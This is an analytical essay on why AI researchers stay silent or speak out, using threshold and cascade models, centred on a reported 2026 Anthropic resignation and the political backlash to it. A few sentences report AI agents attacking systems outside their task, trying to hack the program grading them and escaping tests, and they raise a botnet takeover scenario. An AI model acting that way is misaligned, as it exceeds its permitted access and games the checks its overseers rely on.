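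Correcting the mistake sometimes changes what people do. In Saudi Arabia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who learned the true figure became more willing to help their wives look for work. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) cites this as evidence that revealing private beliefs can change behavior quickly. But Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* describes a study of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, which found that correcting such mistakes may not increase climate action. Knowing that others agree doesn't remove every obstacle, and a researcher who learns that colleagues share their doubts about AI may still fear losing their job.

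In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating an opinion that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. An engineer at an AI company who thinks development is too fast could keep quiet, as Noelle-Neumann would predict, or she could falsify her preference by telling colleagues that the worries are silly. If some of them secretly agree with her but believe what she says, the result is pluralistic ignorance. An analyst at a safety nonprofit who privately thinks the danger is overblown could mislead colleagues in the same way.

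Researchers can detect this with a list experiment. They show half the participants four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "My employer should stop building more powerful AI." If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30 percent of participants agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit it. If only 10 percent agreed when asked directly, about 20 percent of participants would be hiding their opinion. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on frontier lab staff.

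### What AI researchers guess about each other

One survey did ask AI researchers to guess their colleagues' opinions. In May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 people who had recently published on natural language processing (NLP), the field behind today's chatbots. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then predicted what share of the field would agree with each.

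Respondents correctly expected the field to be divided over AGI, and 58 percent agreed that understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. On average, they also correctly predicted support for government regulation of NLP, which was 41 percent, although nearly a third expected it to be below 20 percent.

On average, they expected 47 percent of the field to agree that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17 percent did, which made this their largest error. They also underestimated by 19 percentage points the share of colleagues who thought most NLP research was of dubious scientific value. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be less willing to speak in public, or that people who hear them think their views are unrepresentative.

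These researchers therefore didn't show pluralistic ignorance about whether AGI deserved attention. But they overestimated enthusiasm for scaling, which could have discouraged skeptics of scaling from speaking up. Many of those skeptics would have belonged to neither camp, since accelerationists and safety advocates both tend to expect a lot from larger models.

The respondents made up only about 5 percent of the researchers who qualified, and 37 percent had found the survey through Twitter, so they may have known the public arguments better than their colleagues did. But respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error.

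### Thresholds and cascades

Two groups with almost the same opinions can behave in opposite ways. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) explained this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, but he suggested applying the model to strikes, voting and other choices between two options, which would include whether to speak up.

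Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anybody. The person with threshold 1 hears one speaker and joins in, which makes two speakers, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 speak.

If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person still speaks, but nobody is willing to go second, so the other 99 stay silent. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter joked that newspapers would describe the first group as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

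His general formula uses *r(t)*, the share of the group speaking at step *t*, and *F(x)*, the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. People speak at the next step if the current share of speakers meets their threshold, so *r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*. The process stops when *r = F(r)*, because nobody else has a reason to join.

The result can be just as sensitive when thresholds follow a bell curve. Suppose the average threshold is 25 percent of the group. If the standard deviation, which measures how much thresholds vary, is 12 points, about 4 people in 100 end up speaking. If it is 13 points, almost everybody does.

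A rapid change like this in what people say openly is called a preference cascade. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised so many people. Citizens who had hidden their opposition for years discovered within weeks how many others had done the same.

Silence is therefore weak evidence that people are content. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes an extreme case in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Each person needs only one companion, but nobody goes first, so they all wait in frustration. An AI company could be silent for this reason. A clamor is also weak evidence that most people felt strongly beforehand, since many who join a loud campaign against AI might have been happy to stay out of it.

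But real groups may be more predictable than the ones in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko simulated people who sometimes speak a little before their threshold is reached or hesitate after it. With an average error rate of 3 percent, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because somebody usually filled a gap in the thresholds by accidentally speaking early. Random behavior could also start a cascade in a group where nobody would otherwise have spoken first. These effects were stronger in larger groups, so long silence from a whole profession is probably better evidence of what its members think than silence from a team of ten.

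The model is also easy to abuse. Nobody can observe a threshold directly, and Granovetter didn't test the model on real groups in his original article. Someone with little support can always claim that a silent majority is waiting for a signal. Anonymous surveys and list experiments are better evidence than the model for or against such a claim.

### Committed minorities

Experiments confirm that a few people who refuse to give way can change a group. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had participants judge the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer instead, participants made about a quarter as many errors. They could see the lines well in both cases, but an ally made it much easier to say what they saw.

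Damon Centola and colleagues tested larger minorities in 2018. They had ten online groups agree on a name for a person in a photograph, and paid participants when they chose the same name as their partner. The researchers then added people who always insisted on a different name. Minorities of about 25 percent or more won over most of the group, while smaller ones failed.

Neither camp should treat 25 percent as a target. The participants had no reason to care which name they used, and they earned money by agreeing. Someone whose income or moral beliefs depend on the answer would be much harder to convert. Asch's result is more relevant to a lab or a university department, where the problem may be getting people to say what they already think.

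### What an underdog claim does to potential speakers

When someone says "we are few, and our opponents are powerful", cautious people may keep quiet because they expect few others to join them, or because they expect punishment. If everyone in Granovetter's first crowd believed that only half as many people were speaking as really were, one speaker would no longer be enough to get the person with threshold 1 to speak, and the cascade would stop immediately.

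But other people enjoy defying power, or think their voice matters more when few others are speaking. If an underdog claim lowered one person's threshold in the second crowd from 2 to 1, all 100 people would speak. The claim's effect depends on who hears it and how close the group is to a cascade.

Whether people speak up probably also depends on how much they have to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining than teachers with tenure would. Similarly, stories about powerful opponents might encourage a tenured professor to speak about AI but persuade a junior employee to wait. A camp that constantly describes itself as weak could then attract bold outsiders and lose the insiders who know most about the companies.

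Calling the other side fringe should mostly discourage its members from speaking up. When Sacks declared that the doomers had been proved wrong, an engineer worried about AI risk might have concluded that speaking up would be embarrassing. The meta-analyses suggest that the average effect of such a claim would be small, and the claim could also provoke the other side's most committed members.

Most of this research measures whether people think others agree with them, while underdog claims about AI usually concern money and political office. Safety advocates can say that the industry is much richer and still point to polls in which most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Together, these claims give people an opponent to defy without suggesting that they are alone. Accelerationists have less public support to cite, but while their allies ran federal AI policy, they could reassure anyone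 who feared official punishment.

Researchers could test this by inviting AI engineers to sign a public letter. They would randomly tell some that their side was badly outspent, tell others that most of their colleagues agreed, and tell the rest nothing. If all three groups signed at the same rate, underdog claims would have much less effect on whether people speak up than either camp seems to think.

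### The stigma around extinction risk

Scientists have a particular reason to care about their reputation among their peers, who review their papers and grant applications. They may also drop a subject without anyone ordering them to. In 2003 members of Congress attacked federal grants for research on subjects such as sexual behavior, and the sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the researchers affected. About half said they now left controversial words out of their applications, and about a quarter said they had abandoned whole topics. These results are self-reported, and pressure from peers might work differently from pressure from politicians.

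Several authors have described a similar reluctance among AI researchers to discuss human extinction. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) records the argument that researchers should keep quiet about such worries because public discussion could endanger funding, invite regulation or cause another AI winter. He adds that many researchers may have "Terminator-aversion", a habit of associating any mention of AI risk with Hollywood films.

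In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggested that there was so little technical writing on the subject partly because computer scientists did not customarily discuss the potential harms of new technology in their papers. A researcher could therefore have stayed silent out of habit, without fearing anyone.

By April 2023, David Krueger thought the main reasons for dismissing the risk were "cultural and historical". In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), he wrote that cycles of hype and disappointment had led researchers to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction.

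All these authors take the risk seriously, so the explanation is convenient for them. Some podcast guests offer similar explanations. Koçak and colleagues found six speakers who attributed delays in AI safety to complacency, denial or self-censorship. Another speaker attributed talk of extinction to male status anxiety. Neither theory about motives helps much in judging whether AI is dangerous.

The 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues provides some better evidence that concern was more common than public discussion suggested. In it, 36 percent of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war this century. Yet the following spring Krueger was still asking why more experts weren't speaking up. Fear for their reputations may not have been the reason, since people can hold an opinion for years without campaigning about it.

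The subject became much more respectable in 2023. In an article that OODA Loop excerpted that year, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven wrote that an "extreme view" had become "a mainstream talking point". After the heads of the leading labs endorsed the statement on extinction that May, the computer scientist Andrew Ng replied in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he didn't understand the worry. But he described some of the signatories as scientists he really respected and called for a serious conversation. Joining an argument between respected colleagues is much less risky than joining one with people everybody considers cranks.

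The AI Impacts surveys found less concern about extremely bad outcomes in 2023 than the year before, so researchers don't seem to have spoken more because they were more worried. A weaker stigma would explain the increase, but so would ChatGPT, which gave journalists a reason to ask. Nobody seems to have measured the stigma before and after the statement, so the separate effect of weaker stigma is unknown.

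The anonymous signatures on the July 2026 letter on pacing suggest that some people are still reluctant to speak openly. But within the field, talk of extinction had become routine enough that many researchers discussed their own estimates of its probability. Most outsiders had apparently never noticed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that an online panic followed when millions of people found out in September 2026.

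## A resignation in September 2026 and the campaign that followed

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and said he had done so for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Within a week Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower AI development, and President Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax. Each camp accused the other of running a coordinated campaign. Most of this happened in public posts, so some of the accusations can be checked.

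### What Coxon wrote

In the first of seven posts, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third, he said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private.

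In later posts, which paddo quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. He thought a private company shouldn't make this decision, and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the commercial pressure around it, but never called it fake.

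Coxon didn't reveal any misconduct, though some headlines called him a whistleblower. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He worried that the pressure to move fast would lead teams to skip steps, and that models had begun to notice when researchers were testing them. He also thought the industry was sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that people could use this fear to justify pressing on. His thread was therefore partly a forecast and partly a report of what his colleagues believed, which he was in a good position to know.

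Coxon gave up money by leaving. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they can keep any of their shares, and Coxon told Axios he had been there for four. If he had stayed two more months, he would have secured his first shares at about the time of the company's record share offering in November. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked OpenAI too, and a successful campaign to slow the industry might well lower their value. This is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, though he could still be wrong about extinction.

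Coxon's opponents argued over how long he had worked at Anthropic, with some saying only six weeks. The blogger paddo repeats the figure of four months but also cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it about two. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the extinction claims are absurd but defended Coxon against what he called lies. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he suggested that an inaccurate AI-written profile had caused some of the confusion. He also found no real evidence for a thread's claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative. His time at Anthropic matters fairly little, because Coxon had spent most of his three years at OpenAI.

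### How far it spread

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. The first post had about one like for every 214 views. Most people who saw it probably didn't read much further. On 10 September, the first post had about 115 million views, and the third, which contained the claim about everyone dying, had about 24 million.

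Politicians responded within two days. Ted Cruz, who had led the push to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, although paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting one. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

The best evidence on the wider public comes from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports the firm's finding that AI's salience rose more in one week than in the whole of the past year. Salience is how much a subject is on people's minds, whichever side they take, so people who mocked Coxon would raise it as much as people who were worried. The one-week rise could also have been small if salience had barely risen over the year.

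### Colleagues who agreed

Companies had mostly stayed silent after earlier resignations, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's third post. "Jacob is correct," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that at more than 10 percent within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

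Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon, and Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by nine people, including Coxon, from the first 72 hours. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that the worry was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wouldn't give a probability of extinction but called the pace "frankly terrifying". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers thought they were building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would give up all his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and promised that the fear wasn't clever marketing.

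Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution", but the company itself declined to comment to three outlets. Anthropic gave CBS a statement about the strength of its safeguards.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of something nobody can measure. It was less unusual among researchers than readers may have assumed. More than a third of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had also given odds of 10 percent or more for an extremely bad outcome, though Hubinger's estimate covered only ten years. People were surprised because it came from the employee whose job is to prevent that outcome.

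### Amodei's essay on pacing

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models advance so that safeguards can keep up. He gave two reasons for having become more cautious over the previous few months. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading their work.

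The damage was small, but Amodei thought an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could be catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to check that it follows its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
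2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

Amodei had opposed the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. He still thought it would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show behavior worth studying, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He accepted that delay has downsides; his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

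The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. paddo saw Amodei's agreement as a way of keeping control, since it "cost nothing and changed nothing". That criticism was too harsh about the first step. In October Anthropic gave this kind of access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But that step doesn't require Anthropic to delay training its next model.

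*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead could gain from limits that stop others from catching up, although it would also have to delay selling its own better models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved toward Karpf's position by proposing principles for legislation.

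### Trump against the "sick conspiracy"

In the same week as Coxon's thread, David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download. On this theory, companies that charge for their models would benefit if frightened politicians restricted the free ones.

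On Monday 14 September Trump addressed the subject in a series of posts, which Basu described in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking panic, and grouped the fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. That same day Trump called Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at the podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Trump told an audience of thousands over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

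Other officials blamed effective altruism. The account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, @DoWCTO, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported for Semafor that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

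Their choice of target is understandable, because effective altruists have funded much of the safety camp and Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction had already damaged the movement's reputation. The label fits Anthropic's leaders less well. Time found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders, but Scribner notes that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. Tracing an opinion to a philosophy also does not answer Coxon's main claim, which was about what people inside the labs believe.

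According to Basu, Trump took an interest because the safety camp gave him a familiar opponent, an elite class of experts telling him no. Andreessen, a private investor, had cast experts in the same role in his 2023 manifesto. Trump claimed to be under siege from people in the safety camp even though he was president, his party controlled both chambers of Congress, and his government could punish their companies. His administration had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year.

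He had some reason to feel threatened. An election was seven weeks away, and some of the richest companies in the world were asking for rules he opposed. But most adults in the AP-NORC poll the following month, not just an elite, thought AI was moving too fast, though far fewer may expect a robot takeover.

Trump made a fringe claim and an underdog claim together, telling listeners that the danger was imaginary and that the people warning of it were strong enough to sabotage the country. Whether or not he believed this, he still bargained, and fifteen days later he announced the White House Accord.

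### A count of the attacks

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies, tried to find out who was behind the backlash. He published his study on 25 September in the newsletter Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts spreading attacks on the safety camp. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

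All nine had existed before Coxon resigned, and each rose sharply afterward. Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the industry or the government. The group included Andreessen's firm a16z, the super PAC Leading the Future, the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. He concluded that the charge of running an organized campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

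Johnston's method can't support that conclusion. He chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so he can't infer from them what share of all the attackers had industry ties. Suppose 1,000 accounts attacked the safety camp that month, and 50 of them had such ties. A researcher who began with the most prominent attackers might easily pick 40 of those 50 and only 10 of the others. Ties would then appear in 80 percent of the sample, but only 5 percent of all the attackers. Prominent accounts matter more because more people read them, but a claim about their influence needs different evidence.

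Johnston also didn't collect a comparable sample of posts supporting Coxon, so he measured only one side of the "just as much" comparison. Many people who write about AI safety for a living work for organizations funded by Coefficient Giving or similar donors, so the same search on that side would probably have found plenty of ties too.

The timing is also weaker evidence of coordination than it seems. Posts of every kind about AI must have increased that week. Amodei had named METR in his essay, so even critics who had never spoken to each other would have started posting about METR. People with the same employers, friends and favorite podcasts often say similar things on the same day. To show that somebody organized the critics, Johnston would need evidence of instructions, payments or identical wording from accounts that claimed to be independent. His use of AI tools is a smaller problem,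 because software can easily misclassify sarcasm, or a post that quotes an attack to reject it, as a real attack.

Some of Johnston's findings count against the theory of an industry campaign. Frequent posters included Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who have no known ties to the industry, and a few critics on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. Johnston also conceded that many well-funded groups were working hard to spread warnings about AI.

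His study does show that official accounts and groups with a financial interest openly took a large part in the attacks, which anyone can check by reading their posts. This makes Sacks's complaint about a coordinated campaign look odd, coming from a presidential adviser whose podcast had the president on the phone. But the study doesn't show that the industry started the backlash, or that the backlash would have been small without the industry's involvement.

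### The evidence that somebody promoted Coxon

The argument that Coxon had organized help starts with the timing. Eighteen minutes before his thread appeared, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him. Three accounts that cover AI policy then shared the thread within 15 minutes. Suspicion extended beyond accelerationists to Torres (2026), who wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* that there appeared to be a coordinated effort to publicize the resignation.

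Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants AGI built, looked into Coxon's past in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He reported that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology, which had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. He wrote that Coxon received $20,159 the next year from a scholarship program at Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but admitted that the exact figure was "online gossip" because the records no longer seemed to be public. Goertzel also cited the advice of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organization, that people who want to make a difference should take jobs at the labs and change them from within.

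Goertzel's account makes it less believable that Coxon was an ordinary programmer who looked at his work one day and took fright. Coxon had apparently moved among people who worried about AI before he trained a large model. He also told TIME that he hoped to do public work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. But people usually join a profession with opinions, and Goertzel himself thought Coxon's fears were sincere. A scholarship in 2022 is also weak evidence that anyone was directing him in 2026.

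The most specific allegation came on 24 September from Pirate Wires, a publication whose founder, Mike Solana, has worked for Peter Thiel's investment firm. According to SmokingJoe's repost, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), Pirate Wires' sources said the public relations firm DEY., which represents many prominent safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organization. One source added that the firm had arranged in advance for interviews with Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

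These sources were anonymous. If they were right, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, which would be a fair reason to trust him less on other matters. Some safety advocates would also have known about the resignation beforehand and planned around it.

The blogger paddo gave the best reply to the evidence about timing. Sources often give news organizations a story early if they agree to hold it until a set time, and anyone who leaves a job with a message to spread may do the same. Paddo also found the claims about funding thin, though nobody had answered them. More importantly, the strongest support for Coxon came from people who still worked at the labs. Anthropic's head of alignment science said publicly that his employer had no plan, which would be much harder for a publicist to arrange than an appearance on CNN.

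Coxon's announcement was therefore probably organized to some degree, as political announcements usually are. But "psyop" implies that the people issuing the warning didn't believe it or were hiding its real purpose, and nothing in the timestamps or the grant records supports that. Good publicity is also a weak explanation for the size of the response, since advocacy groups often hire publicists and almost never get 169 million views.

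### Whether it was a preference cascade

Johnston and the blogger thezvi called the response a preference cascade, which would mean that people were revealing opinions they had been hiding. In paddo's view, this explained the thread's enormous reach. Zeteo's writers had a similar impression and asked the researchers what had taken them so long.

The order of the replies fits Granovetter's model, in which people with low thresholds bring in people with higher ones. Coxon spoke first, when he no longer had a job at Anthropic to lose. Hubinger, who still had one, came next. Wolfe responded to Hubinger's post about three hours later, and Wang and Thomas followed the same day. However, replies to any popular post arrive one after another, including replies from people who were never afraid to speak.

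Most of the prominent speakers had spoken up before. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all warned publicly about AI in 2023, and Pachocki had signed the staff letter on pacing in July. Hubinger had been publishing research on how AI systems might deceive their makers since 2019. None of them was revealing a hidden opinion, though Hubinger put his more bluntly than AI company employees usually do. In a preference cascade, people change what they say while their private opinions stay the same, but Amodei said he had recently changed his mind about slowing down.

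Less senior staff such as Wang, Wolfe and Thomas are more likely to have been part of a preference cascade. Wang said she was writing in a personal capacity, which suggests some caution about her employer, and Coxon's claim that executives soften their language is what one would expect beforehand. But only a handful of these staff spoke up, compared with the more than 1,100 people who had signed the July letter. If there was a cascade inside the labs, it was small, or it had begun before Coxon resigned.

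The audience changed much more than the message did. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thought the message was old and that people had finally become scared enough to believe it. They had new reasons to be scared. Fortune reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from their tests that summer and hacked into real systems.

Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public was already angry about data centers. Several pollsters found that opinion turned against the centers in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. This helps explain why Coxon's warning got more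 attention than Leike's in 2024, but not why it got so much more than the July letter, which also appeared after opinion had turned.

Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible, whether or not it is true, because they keep hearing it, and they then repeat it to others. Something as trivial as an early post happening to pass a threshold of visibility can start the process, so two nearly identical warnings can spread very differently. This seems to fit the 169 million views better than a preference cascade does, because most of those viewers had no secret opinion about AI extinction to reveal.

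Critics on the left explain the warnings differently. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who say their product could end humanity are also saying that it is supremely important and deserves huge investment. The warnings didn't frighten investors away from Anthropic's share offering two months later. But the theory explains Amodei better than Coxon, who left before he owned any of Anthropic's shares. Its proponents also have to answer Trump's question about why a salesman would ask the government to restrict his product. Jacobin could answer that the restrictions Amodei proposed were mild.

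A cascade of either kind can make agreement look more complete than it is. By 10 September, Hubinger's reply alone had 40 million views. An Anthropic engineer who thinks the risk is far below 10 percent would now have to contradict a senior colleague in front of a large audience to say so, and might keep quiet instead. Zeteo's list can't show how many such engineers there are, because it includes only people who agreed with Coxon.

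## Cases of people who spoke up, and what it cost them

Coxon left Anthropic before he owned any of its shares, and several former colleagues backed him in public. Other people in the AI dispute have lost jobs, faced lawyers or had their anonymity taken away. Nearly all the documented threats to jobs and money affected people who warned about AI, and most involve OpenAI. The best-known case on the accelerationist side is Guillaume Verdon, who lost his anonymity.

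| Who spoke | What they had at stake | What happened to them | Whether others followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | His job at Google, at the age of 75 | He resigned first and kept his reputation | Hundreds of scientists signed a warning that month |
| Former OpenAI staff, 2024 | Shares they had already earned | OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel the shares | More former staff criticized the company |
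| "Right to Warn" signers, 2024 | Jobs and future references | Six of the 13 withheld their names | More than 1,100 lab staff signed a milder letter in 2026 |
| Nonprofit critics of OpenAI, 2025 | Legal costs and private messages | OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven groups | One senior OpenAI employee objected publicly |
| OpenAI staff opposed to their president's super PAC, 2026 | Relations with management | The president withdrew a planned gift | Seven employees funded the other side |
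| Signers of the pacing letter, 2026 | Little, since two of the employers endorsed it | No known penalty | Nearly 200 more people signed |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Jobs at OpenAI | OpenAI dismissed them, for disputed reasons | Not yet clear |
| Guillaume Verdon, 2023 | Anonymity | *Forbes* named him, and he carried on | His movement peaked the next year |
| Critics inside effective altruism, 2021–23 | Funding and friendships | Some lost collaborators | About ten people published a critique anonymously |

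### Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He said part of him regretted his life's work. He also wrote on Twitter that Google had acted very responsibly.

Hinton had less to lose by speaking up than almost anyone. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and had sold a company to Google ten years earlier. He later won a Nobel Prize, in 2024. Yet he didn't sign the spring 2023 open letter calling for a pause, because he didn't want to criticize Google or its competitors until he had quit. He didn't cite a contract as the reason. If someone with a career that secure held back out of something like courtesy, a junior engineer with a mortgage will probably hold back more.

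### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. She wrote that people who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), which she thought was likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

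Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he hadn't known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. But a threat can deter people even if no one carries it out. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in shares and sees a 10 percent chance that the company would cancel them over a critical post on X. The expected cost of posting is then $200,000.

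Altman said the provision should never have been in any document and that he was "genuinely embarrassed", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper then found his signature on papers that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. This made his claim of ignorance harder to accept, though he may have signed without reading closely. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and release former staff from it.

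Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024) that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, had refused to sign and, according to VentureBeat, chose to give up his shares so that he could criticize the company. The New York Times put their value at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. He should be able to keep them now that OpenAI has retreated, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

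Both men then spoke out repeatedly. In April 2025, they joined other former employees in signing an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure, and were among twelve who asked a judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune reported. Hilton's case is good evidence that the contract had mattered, because he said it had and because he began criticizing the company soon after it released him, but it doesn't show how many others the contract silenced. Most of OpenAI's former employees still haven't criticized it publicly, and many may have no complaint.

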